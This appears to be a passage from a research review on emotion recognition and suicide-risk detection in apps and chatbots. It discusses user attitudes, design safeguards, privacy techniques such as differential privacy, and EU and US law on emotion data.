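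OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, although it might refer threats against other people. Under that policy, the user or the contact has to call emergency services. ChatGPT encourages users in crisis to call, but they may be the least able to do so.

Losses at each stage add up. Suppose the software flags 80% of people at serious risk, reviewers approve 90% of those cases, half of the people have a trusted contact, and 70% of contacts respond in time. Only about 25% of people at serious risk would get a timely response. Perfect detection would raise this to about 32%, whereas getting everyone to name a contact would raise it to about 50%. The real figures are unknown, but in this example the lack of trusted contacts is a bigger obstacle than the software's accuracy.

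### Samaritans Radar and Facebook

Two earlier systems handled consent differently from Trusted Contact. Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched an app called Radar in October 2014. It scanned the tweets of everyone a user followed on Twitter for phrases such as "tired of being alone" and emailed the user when it found one. The people who wrote the tweets had not agreed to this and did not know when an alert went out.

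Critics, many of whom had experience of mental illness, objected that a bully or stalker could sign up as easily as a friend and learn when someone was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended its Radar app after nine days and later closed it permanently. The app failed at the contact stage because it let people sign themselves up to receive alerts.

Facebook introduced automated suicide detection in 2017. According to Roemmich and Andalibi's *Data Subjects’ Conceptualizations of and Attitudes Toward Automatic Emotion Recognition-Enabled Wellbeing Interventions* (2021), its software scanned all posts for signs of imminent harm. It offered flagged users a helpline number and a chat with a crisis worker. A human reviewer also decided whether to ask the police for a welfare check, a visit to see whether the person was safe.

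Users could not opt out of Facebook's scanning. A company representative said people opted in "by using Facebook". The system therefore covered far more people than Trusted Contact, and police could reach someone who had no friend to name, but users could not choose who would come to their door. In schools, GoGuardian's Beacon software similarly scans pupils' searches, chats and emails for signs of suicide risk, and the company obtains consent from the school instead of from each family.

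### What people thought of automated help

Roemmich and Andalibi analysed interviews with 13 US social media users to find out what people think of such interventions. These appear to be the same interviews that Andalibi and Buss used, since the recruitment figures and interview lengths match, which would make this the third paper based on them. Interviewers asked participants how they would feel if a platform used its readings of their emotions "to support your wellbeing or help you feel better". They deliberately didn't specify the kind of support, so participants may have pictured different things, such as a helpline number or an advert for therapy.

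Most participants disliked the idea. Some doubted that software could help or care. One, who had been suicidal, said that getting a hotline number from Google "did not strike me as very effective", and wanted "real empathy from a real person". Another was put off by the lack of training, since a therapist "went to grad school for it". They also said that someone might post a sad tweet but would still rather call a friend.

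Others distrusted the company. "It's just trying to sell you something," said one participant, who admitted that some support might feel nice during a lonely period. This objection would not apply to a charity, and several participants were more open to interventions that academic researchers developed or could learn from. The complaint about empathy is harder to answer, although software that alerts a friend to call does not need to provide empathy itself.

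A minority of participants became more positive about the software when they thought about other people, but still did not want it used on themselves. They imagined it helping people who had no family and were "using social media as a cry for help", or preventing suicides and school shootings.

Roemmich and Andalibi speculate that companies' publicity had taught participants to see surveillance as a public good. A simpler explanation is that most people do not expect to be in crisis themselves, so they notice the intrusion when they imagine being monitored but the benefit when they imagine monitoring a suicidal stranger. If so, their support for protecting "people at risk" is weak evidence that those people would accept monitoring.

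Most participants were still worried when they considered the intervention for other people. One imagined how people would react to a machine saying, "Hey, you sound angry. Please call this number." Another feared that the authorities would investigate people over a misunderstood remark, and a third feared that parents would use the technology to monitor their children. Participants wanted people to have a choice. One thought the intervention would be good unless it was forced, in which case "things have gone too far".

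Some participants set conditions for accepting it:

- **Accuracy.** The software should understand what a post means, and any help should be relevant. One participant would have liked to hear about new treatments for their condition.
- **Sensitivity to context.** One participant would welcome an advert for a clinical trial for a rare physical illness but thought advertising based on mental health was "slimy". Another drew the line at situations where somebody's physical safety was at risk.
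- **A good outcome.** If it worked and they felt better, said one participant, "I can't be upset about it." Another wanted some form of certification that the support would not make them feel worse.

People may dislike being read accurately but dislike the prospect of someone acting on an inaccurate reading even more. That would explain why they demand accuracy even though Grill and Andalibi found, probably in the same interviews, that accurate emotion recognition can feel more threatening. The third condition is the hardest to meet because nobody can guarantee an outcome when the alert goes out.

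Roemmich and Andalibi conclude that participants "neither wanted nor needed" these interventions. Some of the quotations don't support a conclusion that strong, including the one from the participant who hoped to learn about treatments. The sample was also small and mostly college-educated, and the researchers note that college-educated people tend to have more support from friends and family.

Lee and colleagues found more favourable views when they interviewed 29 people about therapy chatbots. Most were cautiously positive, but 11 of the 17 who were asked about AI therapy without any human involvement thought it was unacceptable. Several participants doubted that AI could handle a suicidal crisis. The researchers excluded anyone with a history of suicide attempts, so they could not interview the people who would know most about what helps in such a crisis.

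### Reaching people who would not ask for help

Some people in serious danger never ask for help, and detection does not depend on their asking. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who are seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. Such a person may tell a chatbot something they would never tell their sister, because they don't want to trouble her. If the software can get the sister to call them, it may do something no helpline could, since a helpline has to wait for the person to call.

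An optional feature serves these people badly. Lockman expects those who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant to name a contact. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset to follow. Facebook avoided both problems by scanning everyone, but this removed the choice that Roemmich and Andalibi's participants most wanted. Reaching more people therefore tends to mean getting less consent from them, even with better software.

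The harm from an unwanted intervention depends mainly on its form. A helpline number on the screen briefly irritates a person who doesn't need it. A message to a friend reveals something private and may be embarrassing. A police visit can frighten someone who was never in danger, and can lead to detention or violence. Roemmich and Andalibi cite research showing that members of racial and ethnic minorities are more likely to be admitted involuntarily to mental health institutions, and that police violence in the United States disproportionately affects Black, Brown and Indigenous people. The same alert could therefore help one household and endanger another, even if the software is equally accurate for both.

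The case for detection is therefore good when it leads to an offer of help that people can ignore, even if many of the flags are wrong, but much weaker when it leads to a police visit. A visit may save the life of someone in immediate danger, but Roemmich and Andalibi give no figures on how often Facebook's welfare checks saved lives or did harm. They call for research with people who have been through one. That research could ask whether those people still confide in anyone online, because they may stop disclosing distress after a disclosure has brought police to their door.

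## Design choices that protect users

Designers decide what an emotion recognition system collects, who sees its output and what happens next. Each choice addresses a particular concern and may not help with others. For example, a pause switch lets users keep an afternoon private, but it doesn't correct a wrong emotion label from that morning.

The table lists the main design choices, the concerns they address and a grade for the evidence behind each choice. "Tested" means researchers gave people the feature, or something close to it, and measured the results. "Requested" means users or patients asked for it, and "proposed" means only researchers have recommended it.

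| Design choice | Concern it answers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Consent that people can renew or withdraw | One signature covers inferences they did not foresee | Requested |
| Pausing | Sensors record moments people want to keep private | Requested; available in some studies, effect unmeasured |
| Active entry instead of passive sensing | Sensors collect things people did not choose to tell | Tested, with mixed results |
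| Choice of data source and recipient | Some data reveal too much or reach the wrong people | Requested |
| Correction | The label is wrong | Requested |
| Showing uncertainty | People trust weak readings too much | Proposed |
| Leaving interpretation to the user | A label can change how people feel | Partly tested |
| Human review before action | A wrong reading leads to harm | Requested; in use, effect unmeasured |
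| A plan agreed in advance | Patient and software disagree, or an alert surprises someone | Proposed |

### Consent and pausing

Most people agree to tracking once, on a form, before they have seen what the software infers. Dynamic consent gives them continuing explanations and lets them allow or refuse each use of their data as it arises. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care* (Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews in which clinicians, researchers and ethicists urged this approach. Other researchers have suggested that the system delete the data after a set date unless the person renews permission.

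In *Smartphone-Based Self-Monitoring in First Episode Psychosis*, 80% of the people interviewed were willing to use an app in their everyday care, but they wanted to decide which data it collected, who could see the data and for how long. One wanted the care coordinator to ask permission before each viewing because "consent can change".

Frequent requests for consent may lead people to tap "accept" without reading. Some also doubt that refusing makes any difference. The young adults in *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth* disliked having their data collected but saw no way to prevent it. More consent screens will not help someone who believes the company will take the data anyway.

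Illness complicates users' decisions to share data or stop tracking. In *Improving the Utility, Safety, and Ethical Use of a Passive Mood-Tracking App*, people with bipolar disorder worried that when unwell they might share their data with someone who could harm them. Some thought they might become paranoid about the app and delete it. The app should probably still let them stop immediately, because continuing to track them after they refused would confirm their fear. But a day's delay before sharing data with a new person would give users time to reconsider.

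Patients in several studies asked for a pause switch. Wyant and colleagues' participants had one for location tracking, but its effect is unknown. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026) describes a workplace well-being app that gives users more control. They can review what the app recorded, control its sensing of their surroundings, and see the model's estimates with explanations. The researchers can also observe how people use these controls, which could provide some of the missing evidence about their effects.

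Pausing location tracking can reveal that a patient has something to hide, for example if a clinician sees a gap every Saturday night. A pause switch protects patients better if the gaps it leaves look the same as those caused by a flat battery.

### Asking people instead of sensing them

Active tracking, in which users enter data themselves, addresses the complaint that software collects information people never chose to share, but the preference for it over passive sensing is small. *Service Users' Views on Digital Remote Monitoring for Psychosis* reports a survey of 309 people. About 47% were comfortable with university researchers using active tracking and 43% with passive sensing, while 18% and 24% were uncomfortable. About 20% were uncomfortable with each method when the data would be shared with their care team. Roughly a third were unsure or skipped the question about researchers,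 so many people may not have settled views.

The type of sensor data matters more. Users of MiWaves, an app that sends personalised messages, were comfortable answering its personal questions, with an average rating of 4.38 out of 5. They averaged only 2.81 out of 10 when asked about an app that passively collected their text messages, according to *It felt more real* (2025).

People also tire of answering questions. *Digital Phenotyping for Adolescent Mental Health* (2025) reports that on the last day of a two-week study, 14 users were still entering data, while 36 were still contributing passive data. Some people with depression prefer sensors for emotional reasons. A review of user experience in depression by Astill Wright and colleagues found that many users welcomed passive sensing because it replaced repetitive questionnaires about negative symptoms.

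Replacing sensors with questions protects privacy but takes more effort and sometimes worsens mood. As a compromise, Astill Wright and colleagues propose in their 2026 recommendations that sensors look for an early change and the person then confirm it with a mood questionnaire. Users could also switch off any data stream they found intrusive. Using sensors to decide when to ask would reduce the number of questions, and the person could respond before the software treated a change in sleep as a change in mood. This approach would not help someone who objects to the sensing itself.

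### Choosing what to collect and who receives it

Designers can often choose a less revealing version of the same signal. To help show whether someone is becoming withdrawn, a phone can detect how much speech is nearby without recording any words. In *Subjective Perceptions of Digital Phenotyping Measures of Negative Symptoms*, people at high risk of psychosis and their relatives were more worried about speech detection than about location tracking, movement tracking or surveys, although their average concern was only slight. Many of those who worried had assumed the phone would save their conversations. Their concern eased when interviewers explained that it would not, but a few still disliked the idea of a phone listening in the background.

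The explanation helped because it corrected a misunderstanding of the system. If the phone had been recording conversations, the same reassurance would have made people feel safer without protecting them. Users can rarely check such an explanation themselves, so an outside audit of the software would make it more useful.

People's comfort also depends on who receives an inference. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, 18 ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves, drawn from their own conversations. On a five-point scale, their average comfort was 3.75 with the AI platform using an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it, and 2.34 with outside tools acting on it. Even among the nine participants with high general privacy concern, average comfort with the platform's use was 3.56.

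One participant reasoned that they had accepted the platform's use of their data in exchange for help with emails, but had no such agreement with an advertiser. The sample was small and familiar with AI, and most of the inferences were not about emotion. Still, the result supports asking users for separate permission for each recipient and keeping outside sharing off until they turn it on.

### Correcting a reading

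Letting users correct a chatbot's inferences solves only part of the problem. In the same study, participants rated 22 of the 215 inferences as inaccurate and uncomfortable, and another 15 as accurate but uncomfortable. Correction would help with the inaccurate ones, but people also need a way to delete accurate inferences that make them uncomfortable, or to restrict their use. One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work did not think it needed to remember "any sort of emotional things".

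Users of other systems have also asked for control over the software's inferences about them. Older people in *Development and User-Centered Evaluation of Smart Systems for Loneliness Monitoring* wanted to see, understand and adjust these inferences in real time. *Speejis* (2025) tested software that adds emojis to voice messages based on the emotion it detects in the speech. Participants thought the sender should be in control if possible, and said that marking the emojis as AI-generated would remove their concerns about who had added them. An emotion label in a medical record could carry a similar mark, so that a later doctor would not mistake it for a clinician's judgement.

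A button for correcting emotion labels will not help people who defer to the system's judgment, as some KnowMe users did with its description of their personality. Corrections also need to reach everyone who received the original label, or a patient may correct it on their phone while the clinic keeps the old one.

It is also unclear whose judgment should prevail when a user disputes the software's reading. A person in a manic episode may sincerely "correct" an accurate warning, and a clinician may dismiss a patient's accurate correction as a symptom. Keeping the patient's account and the software's reading side by side would at least let someone investigate the disagreement.

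### Displaying a reading without telling people what they feel

In Hollis and colleagues' experiment with sweat sensors, calling the same signal "stressed" or "engaged" changed the emotions people reported. A display could instead show "your heart rate rose at 3 p.m." and prompt the wearer to describe what was happening. The wearer would still get useful information but would decide what it meant.

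Clinicians can do the same. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues give the example of a clinician who could compare a patient's usual sleep with population benchmarks and ask, "What's keeping you up at night?" The two would then work out what is normal for that patient, given their job and family. The software infers less with this approach, so it has fewer chances to be wrong, but the approach is less useful for someone who wants a warning between appointments.

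Forecasts need particular care because they can affect how users perceive their moods. In *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy* (2026), users of menstrual cycle apps described this effect, and one compared the AI predictions to an oracle. Several also knew that things other than their cycle could affect their mood, and they resisted following the app mindlessly. When a prediction was wrong, one participant tried to explain a puzzle that the app's mistake had created: "What is it that affects my mood if it's not my own body?"

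*Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), an experiment with social media users, suggests that some people reject emotion readings that don't fit. One group saw an analysis of the emotions in messages they had written. Opinions were polarised, and four participants said the dashboard did not match how they actually felt. The software missed context, so people disregarded its feedback. Ignoring inaccurate readings protects users from them, but people who learn to ignore the display may also miss accurate readings.

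Showing how uncertain a reading is could help people decide when to trust it. For example, a depression screener might display a note that most people with this result do not have depression, instead of a red warning. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether such a note reduces the harm from a wrong emotion label. The note could also give someone who needs help a reason to dismiss the result.

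The advice a tracker gives after detecting an emotion needs as much thought as the detection. Liu and colleagues propose "emotion support", helping people express and understand difficult feelings without rushing to remove them. For example, someone grieving for a parent may not want the tracker to suggest a breathing exercise every time their voice sounds sad.

### Does choice improve the experience?

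The clearest recent experiment on choice studied emotional support chats, which do not necessarily involve emotion recognition. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Random assignment separated the effect of getting one's choice from differences between people who prefer an AI and people who prefer a human.

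Among the 944 people in the final analysis, those who got the partner they wanted reported more empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction. The overall effects were modest, with standardised coefficients of 0.12 for empathy and 0.18 for satisfaction. These effects came from people assigned to the AI. Getting their choice made no significant difference to people assigned to a human. Another language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so choice seems to have changed how people experienced the conversation more than what the AI wrote.

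This supports asking people before giving them an automated response to distress. But the experiment also shows that preferences can shift quickly. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, conducted with OpenAI, daily chats shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

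If people come to prefer whatever setting emotion tracking starts with, a company that switched it on by default could create the preference it later cited as proof that users wanted it. Asking users again after a few weeks would not fully solve this, because they would be used to the feature by then. Keeping tracking off by default leaves the first decision to the user.

There is even less evidence that these protections improve mental health. The mood-monitoring trials that Astill Wright and colleagues pooled did not compare versions of an app with and without specific safeguards. A trial could do this fairly easily by giving everyone the same tracker and randomly varying whether they could pause or correct it.

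### Human review before action

Patients often accept software as an assistant if a person remains responsible. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 US adults who reported having the disorder. Many thought AI could help monitor symptoms if humans oversaw it. One said that psychiatry is "more than just what the patient is saying" because clinicians also notice how someone speaks and what else is happening in their life.

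Some developers also recommend that predictions not be the only basis for clinical action. *PULSE* (2026) makes this recommendation for a system that combines phone sensing with a language model to predict when cancer survivors might need emotional support. The system's developers want future studies to measure both how many unnecessary alerts it causes and how many chances to help it misses.

Review protects patients only if the reviewer can tell when the software is wrong. In Jacobs and colleagues' antidepressant experiment, clinicians made worse choices when a bad recommendation came with a simple explanation. A reviewer who sees only the score and the explanation has little to check them against. Calling the patient would provide independent information, but a clinic with hundreds of alerts may not have time.

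Human review can also reduce privacy, because another person has to see the emotion reading and perhaps the conversation behind it. This is easier to justify for a possible suicide risk than for a brief low mood. After a mild warning, a system could offer the user an optional questionnaire, and involve a reviewer only when it is about to contact someone else.

### Personalized road maps

Kostick-Quenet and colleagues interviewed 102 people in 2023 to learn how health care could use these systems without becoming less humane. The participants were 20 adolescents aged 12 to 17, 20 caregivers, 20 clinicians, 21 developers, and 21 scholars of ethics, law, policy or philosophy. Eleven of the adolescents had a diagnosis, such as autism, anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and the other nine had none. The adolescents came from a study validating the technology, but the interviews were about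 its use in future care.

The table gives the number of people in each group who raised a concern at least once.

| Concern | Adolescents (20) | Caregivers (20) | Clinicians (20) | Developers (21) | Scholars (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and protection | 16 | 20 | 17 | 16 | 19 |
| Whether the technology is trustworthy | 8 | 15 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Harm to patients | 4 | 18 | 16 | 9 | 18 |
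| Usefulness and fit with clinical work | 4 | 9 | 15 | 15 | 17 |

Patients feared that intimate data would reach people they had not intended to tell. They also worried that software would draw conclusions from a passing state, and that care would become impersonal. Many patients and caregivers were comfortable with clinical use of the data, but not with companies or others using it for other purposes.

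Clinicians feared that the software would miss problems, which could leave patients unprotected, and that it would raise too many false alarms. They wondered whether they would be liable for ignoring the software, or even for declining to use it. Some thought patients would feel overwhelmed by responsibility for their own data. Others worried that patients would leave everything to the device and gradually become less able to describe their own experiences.

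The adolescents raised far fewer concerns about harm than their caregivers. They may have been less worried, or may have had less to say to a researcher. The questions covered privacy and misuse, so the high numbers don't mean that nearly everyone would have raised privacy unprompted.

To address these fears, Kostick-Quenet and colleagues propose a "personalized road map", which the patient, caregivers and clinicians write together when the patient consents. It settles four things in advance:

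- what the system monitors and which of the results it shares;
- when and how people receive the results, such as immediately or at the next appointment;
- which combination of signals triggers a call, a referral or a change of treatment;
- what happens when the software disagrees with the patient or the clinician.

A patient who tends to stop texting friends before a depressive episode might choose to monitor messaging and sleep, but not location. The plan could specify that the clinician sees a monthly summary and phones only if both measures fall for ten days. If a wearable indicates stress while the patient feels calm, the patient and clinician would discuss a possible device error, the circumstances and any symptoms the patient might have overlooked, without assuming that either the reading or the patient is right. The patient could also decline to hear certain inferences, such as a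 forecast of relapse.

Such a plan resembles the agreement between the woman with bipolar disorder and her brother, but includes the clinic. It addresses more of users' concerns than any single switch because it sets out how people will respond to what the software detects. But a patient who depends on the clinic may find it hard to refuse a clause. Writing and updating the plan also takes appointment time, and a threshold agreed in advance still causes misses and false alarms.

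Kostick-Quenet and colleagues propose road maps as a prototype and report no trial of them, and no other published trial appears to exist. Others are developing parts of the idea. *Giving Back*, for example, describes the design of reports that return digital phenotyping results to psychiatric patients. A trial of the whole road map would need to include adults with bipolar disorder or psychosis, because the patients interviewed for the proposal were adolescents with other diagnoses or none.

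### Technical ways to hide data

Engineers can limit who sees emotion data in several ways. These methods protect different things, so users learn little from a claim that an app is "private" or "encrypted" unless they know which method it uses.

With **on-device processing**, a phone or watch records sensor data, analyzes it with a model stored on the device, and shows the result on its screen. The company doesn't need to receive the data or the result.

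**Federated learning** lets a company train a model without collecting users' recordings. The company sends a copy of the model to many phones. Each phone adjusts its copy using its owner's data, then sends back the adjustments while the recordings stay on the phone. The company combines the adjustments into an improved model and sends that out.

**Differential privacy** adds randomness so that a result reveals little about any one person. Suppose a clinic wants to know what share of its patients felt stressed this week. Each patient's phone flips a virtual coin. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it flips again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. A stressed patient's phone has a 75% chance of reporting "yes" and a calm patient's phone has a 25% chance, so a single answer doesn't prove how that patient felt. If 40% of the answers are "yes", the clinic can still estimate that 30%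 of patients were stressed, because 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.40.

Formally, a procedure M is differentially private if, for any result y and any two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data:

Pr[M(D) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) = y]

The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value means more privacy. In the coin example, changing one patient's true answer can make a particular report at most three times as likely, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

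**Data perturbation** alters the input before anyone analyses it. Software might change the pitch of a voice to disguise the speaker but keep enough of the rhythm for another program to infer a mood. It can also hide the mood instead.

**Encryption** scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Typically, the phone scrambles a recording and sends it to a server, which unscrambles it to run the analysis. More advanced methods can compute a result without unscrambling the data, so only the key holder can read the result.

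| Method | What it hides | From whom | What others may still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device processing | Input data, and the inference unless the user shares it | The company and anyone who breaks into its servers | Anyone who can unlock the phone may see the inference |
| Federated learning | The recordings used for training | The company training the model | The adjustments can contain traces of the recordings |
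| Differential privacy | One person's contribution to a group result | Anyone who sees the result | Facts about the group, which may suggest things about its members |
| Data perturbation | Selected features, such as identity | Anyone who receives the altered data | Whatever the alteration leaves intact |
| Encryption | The content of the data | Anyone without the key | Everything, if they have the key |

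Designers can combine these methods. For instance, differential privacy can add noise to the model updates in federated learning, though more noise usually makes the model less accurate. Differential privacy doesn't work well for telling a patient about their own mood, because the noise that protects the individual also obscures the answer.

*Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring* describes a study in which Cho and colleagues' app computed feedback on the phones of patients with mood disorders and sent warnings such as "Recently, your life rhythm is irregular." After the warnings, patients took more steps and got more light during the day. Over a year, patients who received feedback alongside their usual treatment had fewer recurrences and shorter mood episodes. The feedback may have helped them, but the study doesn't show that keeping the analysis on the phone had any effect,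 because nobody received the same feedback from a server.

### Why an encrypted system can still intrude

Chowdhary and colleagues examined how engineers use these methods in 62 papers (61 according to their introduction) published between 2019 and 2024. Thirty-nine papers treated the input data as sensitive. Only six considered the nature of the inference, such as whether someone could use it to manipulate people. About a third of the papers equated privacy with data security, and 13 treated privacy as an obstacle to collecting enough data.

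The difference between 39 and six partly reflects the problem the engineers chose to solve. Someone who builds a safer way to store voice recordings will naturally write about recordings. But most of the methods in the review still let the software infer emotions, so they could not help people who object to having their emotions inferred.

Suppose a man tells his psychiatrist that he is fine because he wants another week before discussing how low he feels. An app from the clinic analyses his phone calls and sends "likely depressed" to the psychiatrist, the only person who can read the result. Even if the encryption works perfectly and no hacker, employee or advertiser sees the data, the man has lost the choice of when to tell his psychiatrist.

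Encryption can't fix this because the psychiatrist is authorised to receive the result. A road map might fix it if the man had agreed that the software would show him the result first. On-device processing would also keep the psychiatrist from seeing the result, although the man might still dislike getting an assessment of his feelings from his phone.

Collecting less sensitive data has a similar limit. Chowdhary and colleagues praise a system for drivers by Bethge and colleagues, the only work in their review that included a user study. The system inferred drivers' emotions from information such as traffic and weather instead of faces and voices, and it let drivers choose which personal data to provide. This design reduces what the system collects, but a driver who wants to keep their anger private may not care whether the software inferred it from their face or from traffic data.

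### Whether some systems should not exist

Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that technical methods cannot resolve all of emotion recognition's privacy problems and that developers could refuse to build it. If inferring someone's emotions is itself the violation, a safeguard that still allows the inference cannot prevent it. Engineers could instead develop ways to block emotion recognition, as two papers in the review did. Testa and colleagues added noise to speech so that software could not recognise the speaker's emotion, and Low and colleagues altered images of faces to hide fleeting expressions that people try to suppress.

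Voluntary systems may not stay voluntary. Experts told Kostick-Quenet and colleagues that self-tracking could become a social expectation, as smartphones have. When one patient uses a mood tracker, it may become harder for the next patient to refuse one, even if the clinic never formally requires it.

The best argument against refusing to build this technology is that some patients want it. Some people with psychosis interviewed by Eisner and colleagues thought the benefits outweighed their privacy concerns, and suggested using location data to get help in a crisis. Some people with bipolar disorder wanted to track their moods constantly. Building nothing would protect people who object, but it would take away an option that others have asked for, often after years of relapses.

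*Applicable Scenarios, Desired Features, and Risks of AI Psychotherapists in Depression Treatment* (2026) also reports demand for AI in depression treatment. In a 2023 online survey of 452 people, 273 suggested using AI for diagnosis and 146 for self-management, such as tracking mood and stress, but respondents also feared wrong diagnoses and breaches of privacy. The researchers present the results as the patient's perspective, but they recruited through a general website for paid tasks, and many respondents had few symptoms of depression.

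Patients' wish for a relapse warning doesn't justify selling them an ineffective one, or using the same model on job applicants or on callers who don't know that software is analysing their voices. The case against using emotion recognition is strongest when the people being analysed have little power to say no and someone else benefits. It is much weaker when an adult has asked for the system, receives the result first and can switch it off without losing care.

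## Legal protection for emotion data

If software analyses a woman's voice and labels her "likely depressed", her legal protection depends largely on who ran the software, and also on where she lives. A hospital owes her confidentiality, a consumer app may owe her little more than its privacy policy promised, and an employer may be breaking the law by using the software at all. The European Union has rules for both the data and the software, while in the United States the rules vary by state and type of company.

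### When an inference becomes health data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), health data are personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. Organisations may process them only if one of a short list of exceptions applies. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the rules on sensitive data broadly. In 2022 it held that they also cover information from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that they apply whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though the seller could not be certain that the medicines were for the customer.

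After these rulings, a company would struggle to argue that the label "likely depressed" falls outside the rules because it is a guess or is wrong. It is less clear whether the rules cover a label such as "stressed". One alert after a bad meeting reveals little about someone's health, but six months of high scores might reveal a lot, and the rulings do not settle when a record of someone's mood counts as a health record.

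A hospital can use a depression label for diagnosis or treatment without separate consent, as long as the staff who handle it have a duty of secrecy. That duty keeps the label from outsiders but doesn't let the patient choose when to tell the psychiatrist. A consumer app will usually need explicit consent for a stated purpose, and the user can withdraw it. An employer can rarely rely on consent, because a worker who fears for their job cannot freely refuse.

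People can also ask for a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected. Correcting a wrong address is simple, but someone who disputes an emotion label has no agreed fact to check it against.

Regulators used the GDPR against emotion recognition before the EU passed the AI Act. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse the emotions of employees and customers, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the authority stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinate to the bank.

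### What the AI Act counts as emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission's examples include facial expressions, voice, gait, heartbeat and the way a person types.

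The Act's definition of emotion recognition does not include inferences from written words. It covers software that infers anger from the rhythm of someone's keystrokes, but not from what they typed. The rules therefore do not apply to a chatbot that looks for signs of suicidal thinking in a conversation, or a program that scans employees' emails for low morale. A company might also be able to avoid the rules by transcribing a phone call and analysing only the words, although the transcript could reveal more than the tone of voice.

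The definition may turn out to be narrower still. Under the GDPR, data count as biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification, and a stress detector can work without identifying its user. The Commission uses the AI Act's broader definition, which has no such condition. But the Future of Privacy Forum points to a passage in the Act's preamble under which the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. If a court applied that passage strictly, many systems that infer emotions without identifying anyone could fall outside the rules.

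The Act is also unclear about whether detecting an illness counts as emotion recognition. Its preamble lists happiness, sadness, shame and other emotions, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The Commission says that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, yet it lists detecting depression among the medical uses of emotion recognition. A company could argue that "likely depressed" describes an illness rather than an emotion. That argument looks weak if the software inferred depression by detecting sadness, but stronger if it predicted a questionnaire score directly from voice patterns. The Future of Privacy Forum notes a similar uncertainty about moods, which the Act does not distinguish from emotions.

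### The ban at work and in education

The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission says the Act singles out these settings because of the imbalance of power in them.

The Commission interprets both settings broadly. The workplace includes home offices and video calls, and the ban also protects job applicants and people applying for a course. The ban stops a call centre from tracking anger in its employees' voices, but not in its customers' voices. The call centre may also use emotion recognition software to train employees if the results are not shared with human resources and do not affect anyone's prospects. Students may choose to use a language app that recognises emotions, but a university may not require it.

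The medical exception is narrow. According to the Commission, therapeutic use means using a medical device with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. The exception does not cover general monitoring of stress or wellbeing, which the Commission says includes detecting burnout or depression at work. An employer therefore cannot justify the depression label by offering counselling to everyone who receives it. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not property or profits. Software that warns a tired lorry driver doesn't need the exception, because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion.

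It is harder to tell whether the ban covers software that detects suicide risk. For example, a school might want to infer from a pupil's voice that they intend to harm themselves. The Act's general definition covers intentions as well as emotions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission interprets the ban as covering both, whereas the Future of Privacy Forum considers this unclear. Even if the ban applies, the school could argue that it needs the software for safety.

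The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

### Notice now, stricter duties later

The EU mostly allows emotion recognition outside work and education, but since 2 August 2026 organisations that use it have had to inform the people exposed to it. A hospital that analysed a patient's voice in the background of a call, as Kintsugi's tool did, would have to tell the patient, provided the tool counted as emotion recognition. This rule addresses one of the most common complaints in the interviews, that a system might read people's emotions without their knowledge.

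However, notice doesn't give people the right to refuse. It also doesn't make an unlawful system lawful, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out, so an employer cannot avoid the ban by putting up a sign. The duty to notify applies only to professional use. The AI Act would not require a man who secretly ran an emotion detector on his wife's voice to tell her, though other laws might forbid the recording.

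The Act classifies the emotion recognition systems it does not ban as "high-risk". Their developers will have to meet standards for data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, which could reduce misreadings and biased results. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for some AI in medical devices and other regulated products. The amendment did not change the definition of emotion recognition or the workplace ban. It also delayed part of the Act's transparency rules, but only for the labelling of AI-generated content, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

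### Why US health privacy law often stops at the app

In the United States, the main health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It applies to most health care providers, to health insurers and to companies that handle patient data for them. If a hospital's software labels a patient "likely depressed", HIPAA protects the label as part of her record. If she downloads an app herself and it produces the same label, HIPAA usually does not apply, because the app's maker is neither her doctor nor working for her doctor. If the hospital sends a copy of her record to an app at her request, HIPAA generally no longer covers that copy.

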